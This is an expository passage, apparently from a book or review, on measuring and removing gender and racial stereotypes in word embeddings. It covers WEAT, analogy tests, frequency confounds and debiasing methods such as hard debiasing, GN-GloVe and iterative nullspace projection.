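These correlations are based on a single pair of words. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, repeated the placement with ten pairs. "Surgeon" fell on the male side of the line between "she" and "he" but on the female side of the line between "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of 320 professions stayed on the same side for all ten pairs. Making a word plural can also change its side, since "surgeons" fell on the female side with "she" and "he".

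This is a serious problem for judging whether a particular word is biased. It is less serious for the correlations, because random errors in the positions would lower a correlation rather than create one. A peculiarity of "she" and "he" shared by both embeddings could have raised the 0.81 correlation between them, but it would less easily explain why the positions agree with the crowd workers' judgments.

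Single pairs of gendered words are unreliable because "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb, as in "man the station", and lawmakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted the male vector from the female one in each. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, which they called the gender direction, g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than any single direction would for random vectors.

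Crowd workers also supplied 100 words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that are associated with one gender by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". Whether a word was closer to "she" or "he" in the embedding matched its expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones, so the embedding encodes both kinds of gender in almost the same way.

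The word "male" lies on the female side of the gender direction, though not as far along it as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases like "male nurse" are the cause. If so, second-order similarity corrects the position of "nurse" but not that of "male", which appears alongside words for women's jobs.

To summarise such associations in one number, they defined direct bias as the average strength of the link between the gender direction and a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

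DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|, summed over the words w in N.

For 327 occupations the result was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues describe as substantial. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the typical occupation is only slightly more gendered than expected by chance. The average doesn't show the words at the extremes, which are the ones that match stereotypes.

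### Softball, football and indirect bias

A stereotype can also connect two words that don't seem to be about gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on the line between "softball" and "football". The five closest to "softball" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Pitchers play softball, but receptionists have no special connection with it. "Receptionist" is close to "softball" because both words are associated with women. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. Deleting "she", "he" and every other gendered word from the table would not remove it.

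To estimate how much of two words' similarity is due to gender, they remove the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction, g, rescale the remainder to length 1, and compute the similarity again. The proportion by which it falls is the gender component, β. Suppose two words have a cosine similarity of 0.20, and their vectors have components of 0.3 and 0.4 along g. Gender contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the similarity, which leaves 0.08. Rescaling raises this to about 0.09, so β is (0.20 − 0.09)/0.20, or about 54%.

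| Occupation | Compared with | Gender component |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcher | softball | −1% |
| Bookkeeper | softball | 20% |
| Registered nurse | softball | 29% |
| Waitress | softball | 35% |
| Receptionist | softball | 67% |
| Footballer | football | 2% |
| Businessman | football | 31% |
| Maestro | football | 42% |

The figures for "pitcher" and "footballer" are reassuring, because a good measure should find that those words are close to their sports for reasons other than gender. The result for "bookkeeper" is harder to interpret, because the measure can't show whether the other 80% of its similarity to "softball" is unrelated to gender or reflects aspects of gender that one direction doesn't capture.

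Indirect bias matters because software is more likely to compare two neutral words, such as a hobby and a job title, than to compare an applicant's file with the word "she".

### The trouble with analogies

Most people know this research through the analogy in Bolukbasi and colleagues' title, and it is the weakest part of the evidence. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?", the standard method looks for the word d with the highest value of

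cos(d, programmer) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman).

The usual software also refuses to return any of the three words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this restriction and asked the Google News vectors again:

| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
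| Man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |

An unbiased answer to the second question would presumably be "doctor", but the software could not return it. Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call the embedding biased for failing to return a word that the program had ruled out.

Allowing the input words as answers isn't a fair test either. It also turns "man is to king as woman is to queen" into "man is to king as woman is to king", and accuracy on the standard analogies falls from 74% to 21%. "Man" and "woman" lie close together, so exchanging one for the other moves the result only a short way, and the nearest word is often the one it started from. Getting "doctor" back is therefore not evidence that the embedding is free of stereotypes.

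Zhang and colleagues go further and attribute the programmer and homemaker analogy to the similarity of the words involved, not to social bias. Similarity could explain why the answer is another occupation, but it is a weaker explanation for why that occupation is "homemaker", the one closest to "she" in the list.

Analogies also leave the researcher a lot of freedom. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper in which Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally reversed the question, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through the top few answers to each question, and such a search can turn up support for almost any prejudice a researcher has in mind.

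Bolukbasi and colleagues had partly guarded against this. For most of their analogies, they had software search for word pairs instead of choosing the questions themselves. It looked for pairs whose vectors were no more than 1 apart and whose difference was most nearly parallel to "she" minus "he". Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of a pair's workers called it appropriate in 72 cases, such as "convent" and "monastery", and saw a gender stereotype in 29, including "sewing" and "carpentry", and "nurse" and "surgeon".

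This procedure can't pair a word with itself either, and its settings affect the results. When Nissim and colleagues used the same formula to find a female counterpart for "doctor", they got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a smaller vocabulary and "gynecologist" with a larger one. With a stricter limit on distance, they got "doctors". The 29 pairs show that the embedding contains differences that parallel gender and that Americans recognise as stereotypes. But they come from the 150 best matches from one search, so 29 in 150 is not the rate of stereotyping in the whole embedding.

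Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases. Their objection applies only to results that rely on completing analogies. It does not affect the order of the occupations, the agreement of that order with crowd workers and with a second embedding, the links through softball, or the finding that the association between "nurse" and women is stronger in the vectors than in the text.

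## Measuring stereotypes in word embeddings

A single analogy or pair of words is poor evidence of what an embedding has learned about gender. Caliskan and colleagues instead compared whole lists of words, taking the lists and the design from a psychological test. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) became the usual way to measure stereotypes in word vectors. Critics have since found that its scores depend partly on how common the words are and which words the researcher picks. A high score also often fails to predict how software built on the vectors will behave.

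### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998, measures how fast people sort words. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant presses one of two keys as quickly as possible. In one round, the left key stands for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are slower in that round, so psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasant things. Psychologists call this association implicit because participants never state an opinion.

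Psychologists report the result as an effect size, Cohen's d. This is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds (on a logarithmic scale), divided by their standard deviation. The 1998 study had 32 participants and found an effect of 1.35 for flowers and insects. An online version with about 39,000 participants found an effect of 0.72 for the association of male names with careers and female names with family.

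Slower sorting on the IAT doesn't show how a person will act. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the WEAT paper, that one laboratory study found people's IAT results did not predict how well they cooperated with others.

### From reaction times to cosines

WEAT replaces response times with cosine similarity. The researcher chooses two equally long lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as words for career and family. Each target word w gets an association score:

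s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

A positive score means that the name is closer to the career words. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words).

Suppose two male names score 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names score −0.04 and −0.08. The male names average 0.08 and the female names −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The population standard deviation of the four scores is 0.073, so the effect size is about 1.92. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the two groups differ but all the names within each group have the same score. The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would give an effect size of 1.67.

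A permutation test then checks whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance. It pools the names, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. Four names allow only six divisions, with differences of 0.14, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.14. The real division gives the largest difference, but a random division would do the same one time in six, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. The formula that Caliskan and colleagues published counts only divisions with a larger difference than the real one. Here it would give a p-value of 0, which would wrongly suggest that four names provide overwhelming evidence. With eight names in each group there are 12,870 divisions, and the choice of formula hardly matters.

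### Results on web text

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from published psychological studies, so they could not pick words that gave the answer they wanted. They dropped names that were too rare in the text and removed the same number of names at random from the opposite list.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
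|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
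| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Every association that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested was in the same direction as in people. The statistically weakest result, for mathematics and arts, had a p-value of 0.018. They also reported large and significant effects in every test when they used the word2vec vectors from Google News instead, so the results do not depend on one training method or one body of text.

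They also applied the method to names from a hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The same names gave WEAT effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 with two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The match is suggestive, but the employers didn't use word vectors, and the comparison assumes that closeness to words like "joy" and "friend" can stand in for an invitation to interview.

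### Why the two effect sizes are not comparable

The table's effect sizes for the association of men with careers, 1.81 for the embedding and 0.72 for people, can't be compared directly because they are scaled by different kinds of variation. The IAT's effect size divides a difference in response times by the variation found when people take the test, whereas WEAT's divides a difference in cosines by the variation among words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liken an embedding to an average over everyone who wrote the text. Averaging hides how much the writers differed from one another, and that variation is part of what an IAT measures.

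A WEAT effect size also does not show how large the cosines were. If all four scores in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.92. It would also stay the same if every score were 0.20 higher, even though the female names would then be closer to career words than to family words, by a smaller margin than the male names. To tell these patterns apart, a researcher has to look at the average score for each group of names.

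Another weakness of the comparison with the IAT is that the opinions people hold openly and the associations they would not admit to both affect which words occur together in their writing. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) therefore argues that WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias and captures neither correctly.

### The correlation of 0.90 with employment

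To compare vectors with facts about the world, Caliskan and colleagues devised a variant, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It gives each word its own normalised score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B).

Here A holds eight female words, such as "woman" and "she", and B holds eight male ones. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each of 50 occupations, taken from American labour statistics. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped job titles they could not reduce to one word. The final list includes some very general words, such as "worker" and "specialist".

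The correlation has at least two possible causes. Writers may use "she" near "nurse" because most of the nurses they write about are women, in which case the vectors reflect employment. Writers may also believe that nursing is women's work and so mention female nurses more often than their numbers warrant. Beliefs about occupations tend to follow who does them, so an embedding that reflected only employment and one that reflected only stereotypes could both correlate strongly with the labour statistics.

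A test on first names supports the factual reading. For 50 names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Jordan", the score correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census. Few people hold a stereotype about what share of Jordans are women, so much of the correlation must come from how writers refer to actual people.

But a high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration. If an embedding doubled every occupation's distance from an even balance of men and women, the correlation would still be 0.90. Occupations where people's beliefs differ from actual employment, or where men and women are equally common, are more informative, but a single correlation over all 50 doesn't show them separately.

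### A century of American text

If word vectors reflect who does which job, their scores should change when the workforce does. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, using separate embeddings for each decade of American text from the 1910s to the 1990s. They averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. This measure resembles WEAT's association score but uses straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity.

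On average, occupations were closer to the words for men throughout the century. This imbalance shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the same occupations rose in census data. A given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women regardless of the text's decade. One formula for all the decades explained 23.6% of the variation in scores, and adding a separate adjustment for each decade raised this only to 29.8%.

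These percentages also show how noisy the scores of individual occupations are. In the decade with the weakest match, women's share of an occupation explained only about 12% of the variation in scores. The match was also weak for 230 personality adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", that people had rated as typical of men or women in surveys in 1977 and 1990. In the weaker of the two comparisons, the ratings explained just under 10% of the variation in the adjectives' scores. The method is therefore better for tracking an average over many words than for dating a change in how people saw one profession.

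Garg and colleagues also found that in every decade of the historical embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the words for men, which employment can't explain. In the Google News vectors, these occupations scored close to zero. Women's share of an occupation explained half the variation in the Google News scores, a correlation of about 0.71. This is well below 0.90, but the study used a different measure and list of occupations.

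Jones, Amin and colleagues traced gender associations with career, family, science and arts through millions of books from 1800 to 2000, and found that they had weakened but not disappeared (*Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*). *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* reports consistent stereotypes across conversations, books, films and television for both children and adults. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared gender associations in 25 languages with the implicit associations of 656,636 people, and found that the associations in a language strongly predicted those of its speakers. This correlation can't establish whether people learn the stereotypes from the language or put them there.

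### Word frequency

WEAT can show a difference where the text contains none. Ethayarajh and colleagues traced one cause to the cosine, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, and those lengths depend on how common the words are. For example, a neutral word might have a vector of length 4 and the same dot product, 2, with both "he" and "she". If the vectors for "he" and "she" have lengths 5 and 4, the cosines are 0.10 and 0.125, and the word appears more closely associated with women. A neutral word would score zero only if "he" and "she" were equally frequent in the text.

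Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They are right about neutral words, whose scores should be zero. For a word that the training text links to one gender, the same error could make the score too high or too low.

The problem is large in practice because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million times. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and trained word2vec and GloVe on the result. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes any link between words such as "nurse" and "she", so an accurate measure would find no gender associations. But words that occurred more than about 10,000 times scored as clearly male on average with both methods, and rare words scored as female with GloVe.

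The researchers also computed an association directly from the co-occurrence counts, as the logarithm of how many times more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones. This measure tilted slightly towards men but did not vary clearly with word frequency. Because it uses only direct co-occurrence, it would miss an indirect association through similar words, such as the one that makes "nurse" more female in an embedding than in the raw counts.

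Word frequency alone probably did not produce the correlation of 0.90, because an occupation's frequency would have to follow its share of women very closely. Frequency is a more serious concern for comparisons over time. The balance of male and female pronouns in American books changed during the 20th century, so part of the trend that Garg and colleagues found could reflect how often writers mentioned women. The size of any such effect is hard to guess because the study used averages and straight-line distances.

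The clearest case of a misleading comparison concerns race. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding on a mixture from all the areas, then trained a copy further on 500,000 tweets from each area, and used WEAT to measure how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were. They compared these scores with surveys, IAT results and housing data, first with no controls, then adjusting for poverty, education, population and region, and finally adjusting only for how common Black names were among all the names counted:

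| Measure in the same area | No controls | Social and regional controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the relationships in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The minus signs were already a reason for doubt, because a measure of hostility to Black people should not be lower where racial resentment is higher.

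van Loon and colleagues explain that pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and that embeddings tend to place common words near other common words. In areas with few Black residents, Black names are rare on Twitter, which moves them towards the unpleasant words. The scores mostly measured how rare the names were. The claim that this accounts for every one of the correlations goes slightly too far, since the figure for segregation is no smaller than it was with the social controls. But a researcher who had stopped at those controls would have reported five significant findings, most of them probably spurious.

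### The choice of words

The result also depends on which words represent a group. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran WEAT with single words instead of lists. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when "masculine" and "feminine" stood for gender, but as more female when "man" and "woman" did. The effect size was 2 both times, because with one word on each side the formula always gives 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. The p-value was 0 both times, but only because they used the formula that ignores ties. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so a p-value that counted the real division could never fall below 0.5.

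Nobody should run the test this way, and Caliskan and colleagues used at least six words in every list. The example still shows how a researcher could choose words to get a desired result, and why it helps to use lists that someone else fixed in advance.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. Zhang and colleagues included RIPA in their test of professions with ten gendered pairs and found that its scores depended on the pair, though Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected the choice to make a negligible difference. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement between the pairs and 1 is perfect agreement, RIPA scored 0.42, slightly worse than WEAT's association score at 0.45. Even capitalising a pair could change the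 result, and "gal" and "guy" hardly agreed with "Gal" and "Guy" (0.03 for WEAT's score). *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) also warns that RIPA's scores depend on how one pairs the words.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the measures on words with an expected gender. These were animal names such as "lioness" and traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", that a 1970s psychological inventory lists as desirable in men or women. Average agreement with the expected gender ranged from 0.17 to 0.42, depending on the measure and the list. However, they used one female and one male word at a time, whereas WEAT normally averages over eight or more, which should cancel some of the noise.

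*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied translated word lists to Wikipedia text in 82 languages. Translation adds another difficulty, because in languages with grammatical gender, nouns of the same gender tend to lie close together whatever they mean. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) reported that nearly all the abstract nouns for both science and art in an existing Spanish version of WEAT were grammatically feminine. They replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "científico" and "científica", and used both forms.

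### Scores and the behaviour of applications

Most people concerned about stereotypes in embeddings worry about what happens when software uses the embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers from 2020 alone that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but they knew of no research that had checked whether lowering scores on these tests makes an application fairer.

They tested this with hundreds of models. They raised or lowered the bias of embeddings either by deleting some sentences before training, such as those that pair "she" with "housekeeper", or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then built applications on each embedding and compared the applications' bias with the embedding's WEAT score.

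One application was coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and it still does if "he" becomes "she". A biased system gets the first version right more often than the second. The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where bias meant the system worked better for tweets aimed at one group than for those aimed at another.

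No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in applications held across the tasks, languages and training methods. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation when the embedding came from word2vec, but none when it came from fastText, a related method that also uses parts of words. For English hate speech, the correlation with one kind of error was positive under one way of changing the embedding and negative under the other. The Spanish experiments showed no positive correlation overall. The training method also affected bias before any changes to the embeddings. When the fastText system flagged a tweet as hateful, it was right 10 percentage points more often for tweets aimed at men, while the word2vec system was right 4 points less often for those tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to judge progress in debiasing and should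 test applications directly.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the earlier study had compared measures of different stereotypes. Its WEAT lists covered career and family, mathematics and science, while its coreference test covered occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the analysis with 45 embeddings, taking the WEAT words from the coreference test data. WEAT's correlation with coreference bias rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists.

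Matching the words did not help with hate speech, where the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends on linking one particular word to another, much as WEAT does, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The high correlations for coreference also came from embeddings that the researchers had changed using an expanded version of the same word lists, which would tend to move both measures together. Embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their source text, might show a weaker correlation.

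### What a WEAT score can support

A WEAT score supports a comparison between particular lists of words in a particular embedding, but it isn't enough on its own to support a claim about the text used to train that embedding. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still considered WEAT a good tool for describing human writing, but the tweets from American cities show that it can mislead there too. Researchers can train a second embedding on shuffled text and see how much of the score remains, or control for how often the words occur. Where counts of how often words appear together are enough, they can use those instead of vectors. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a toolkit for European languages, still reports WEAT effect sizes, with the warning that they may be artefacts of how the vectors are distributed.

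A WEAT score built from matching words can help a developer choose which embeddings to examine first for a task like coreference, but Katô and Miyao advise against using it as a substitute for testing the finished system. In their experiments, a coreference system built on an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others, on an accuracy scale (F1) from 0 to 1.

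## Removing gender from word embeddings

Most methods for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings delete the directions along which the vectors encode gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues published the best-known one with their programmer and homemaker analogy. Their method makes "nurse" exactly as similar to "she" as to "he", but it leaves "nurse" close to "receptionist". Later methods choose the directions more carefully, and some come with a mathematical guarantee, though only for certain kinds of classifier. Some researchers doubt that anyone should remove the associations at all.

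### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their main method hard debiasing. It starts from the gender direction g, a vector of length 1 that they had computed from ten pairs such as "she" and "he". The first step, neutralising, subtracts from each gender-neutral word w its component along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

The second step, equalising, deals with pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ in gender and nothing else. In the Google News vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother". Neutralising "babysit" doesn't fully correct this, because the two grandparents also differ in directions other than g. Equalising takes the average of the pair, removes its component along g to get ν, and places the two words symmetrically on either side. If g points towards female words, the new vectors are

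grandmother ← ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g
grandfather ← ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g.

Suppose vectors have three entries and the first is gender. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48), and "babysit", already neutralised, is (0, 1, 0). The similarity of "babysit" to "grandmother" is 0.8, and to "grandfather" 0.64. The average of the two grandparent vectors, ν, is (0, 0.72, 0.24). Equalising changes "grandmother" to (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) and "grandfather" to (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24), so "babysit" now has a similarity of 0.72 to both.

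The method needs a list of words to leave alone, since "queen" should stay female. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words by hand, using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier on them to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. Everything else counted as neutral. The classifier made a fair number of mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.63, where 1 would mean finding every gendered word with no false alarms. Some words have no right answer because they have both neutral and gendered senses, such as "nursing", which can mean the profession or breastfeeding.

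Equalising can also remove useful distinctions between words. For example, "grandfather" has a legal meaning, as in "to grandfather a regulation", that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested hard debiasing by repeating their search for word pairs that parallel "she" and "he". Crowd workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the top 150 pairs before debiasing and 6% after, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The embedding's female counterpart to "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Among the five occupations closest to "softball", "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress", but "bookkeeper" remained. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity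 and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points out of 100.

The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used nearly the same direction that the method had removed. After neutralising, the difference between two neutral words, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", has no component along g, so it can hardly be parallel to "she" minus "he". The softball result is more informative because neither "softball" nor "receptionist" is gendered by definition, but it is a single example.

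### Confining gender to one coordinate

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected that hard debiasing relies on an error-prone classifier and removes information that fields such as medicine need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors and is designed to confine gender to the last entry of each, so that developers can use or drop that entry.

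The training minimises a sum of three terms,

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E.

J_G is GloVe's ordinary loss. J_D rewards a large difference between the last vector entries of words that are male by definition and those that are female by definition. J_E is the sum, over neutral words, of the squared dot product between the vector's remaining entries and a gender direction, so training pushes these products towards zero. The program re-estimates the gender direction at the start of each pass through the data.

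GN-GloVe removed less gender than hard debiasing by the usual measure, the average size of occupations' components along "he" minus "she". That average was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe was better at separating definitions from stereotypes. Each of 440 questions tested which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", for example a definitional pair ("waiter" and "waitress"), a stereotypical pair ("doctor" and "nurse") and two unrelated pairs. The definitional pair matched best 97.7% of the time in GN-GloVe, compared with 84.1% after hard debiasing and 80.2% in GloVe. On 40 questions built on two pairs that were not used to train GN-GloVe, it scored 75%, while the hard-debiased vectors scored 25%, the same as random guessing.

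Zhao and colleagues also built coreference systems on each embedding and tested whether they matched pronouns to occupations as well when the sentence went against a stereotype:

| Embedding | F1, stereotypical sentences | F1, anti-stereotypical sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender entry | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

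All four systems scored within 0.6 points of each other on ordinary text. Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap with almost no loss in score, but nearly 16 points remained. These results are the best evidence for the early methods because they concern what software does.

Both methods were designed for English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, says it is unclear whether they can work in languages with grammatical gender.

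### What remains after debiasing

A small example shows how a stereotype can survive the deletion of the gender direction. Let the first entry again stand for gender, with positive values for female:

| Word | Before | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Captain | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

Removing the gender component changes the similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist" from 0.87 to 0.8, and to "captain" from 0.02 to 0.6, so "receptionist" is still the nearer of the two. In real embeddings the gender component is usually far smaller than the 0.6 in this example. For two words with components of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the Google News vectors, it contributes only 0.0064 to their similarity, so removing it hardly changes which words are neighbours.

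In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remains in debiased embeddings. They picked the most gendered words in the original embeddings, leaving out those on each method's list of gender-specific words, and tested the same words in the debiased versions. In one test, a program sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using their gender labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled male or female and tested it on 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had leaned male in the original embeddings, and correlated this with the profession's original position between "he" and "she".

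| Test | Hard debiasing: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender of held-out words recovered | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions' neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two tests. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hide bias. The gender direction measures a word's association with gender well, but the association doesn't depend on that direction alone. They also consider analogies and closeness to "she" a minor worry. A program that screens résumés is more likely to discriminate by learning to prefer some implicitly gendered words over others, and it can still do that with debiased vectors.

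The clustering and classification results somewhat overstate the remaining stereotypes. The most female words in the test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related to women by meaning, so any embedding that preserves meaning will put them together. The professions are a fairer test, and there the correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. GN-GloVe barely changed the correlation, so some gender information lies outside its last entry and remains when a developer drops that entry.

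Another approach changes the text before training. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) recounts that Lu and colleagues balanced a corpus by swapping pairs such as "she" and "he", and that Hall Maudslay and colleagues made each swap with a probability of one half. If "nurse" occurs 80 times near "she" and 20 times near "he", random swaps would bring both counts to about 50. However, "nurse" and "receptionist" could still share many other neighbours, and the developer has to retrain the embedding.

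### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction isn't enough, an obvious next step is to keep removing directions until none reveals gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method that finds these directions from data. They train a linear classifier to predict whether a word was originally male or female. Such a classifier computes a score u·x for each word vector x, so it uses only the component of x along its own weights u. They delete that component,

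x ← x − (u·x / ‖u‖²) u,

train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. The vectors that score zero under a classifier form its nullspace, hence the name iterative nullspace projection.

In the three-word example, a second classifier could still distinguish "receptionist" (0, 1, 0) from "captain" (0, 0, 1) by subtracting the third entry from the second. Deleting that direction turns both words into (0, 0.5, 0.5) and "nurse" into (0, 0.7, 0.7). This removes gender, but also everything else that distinguished the three jobs. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, so they can lose a few dozen directions and keep most of their meaning.

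Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, which cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions from data worked better than defining them by pairs such as "she" and "he". After ten rounds a classifier was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions defined by pairs. Similarity between the vectors also correlated better with people's judgements of word similarity (0.49, up from 0.37), so the deletions did no damage by that measure.

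But a small neural network, which can combine entries in more complicated ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, so a developer who tested only with that type would have wrongly concluded that the embeddings no longer contained gender information.

Professions also kept many of their neighbours. The correlation between their original gender association and the share of gendered words around them fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may count as male by this measure because it lies near other scientific words that were originally associated with men. Bringing the correlation to zero would require separating "chemist" from words related to chemistry, which is undesirable.

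### LEACE and the condition for linear erasure

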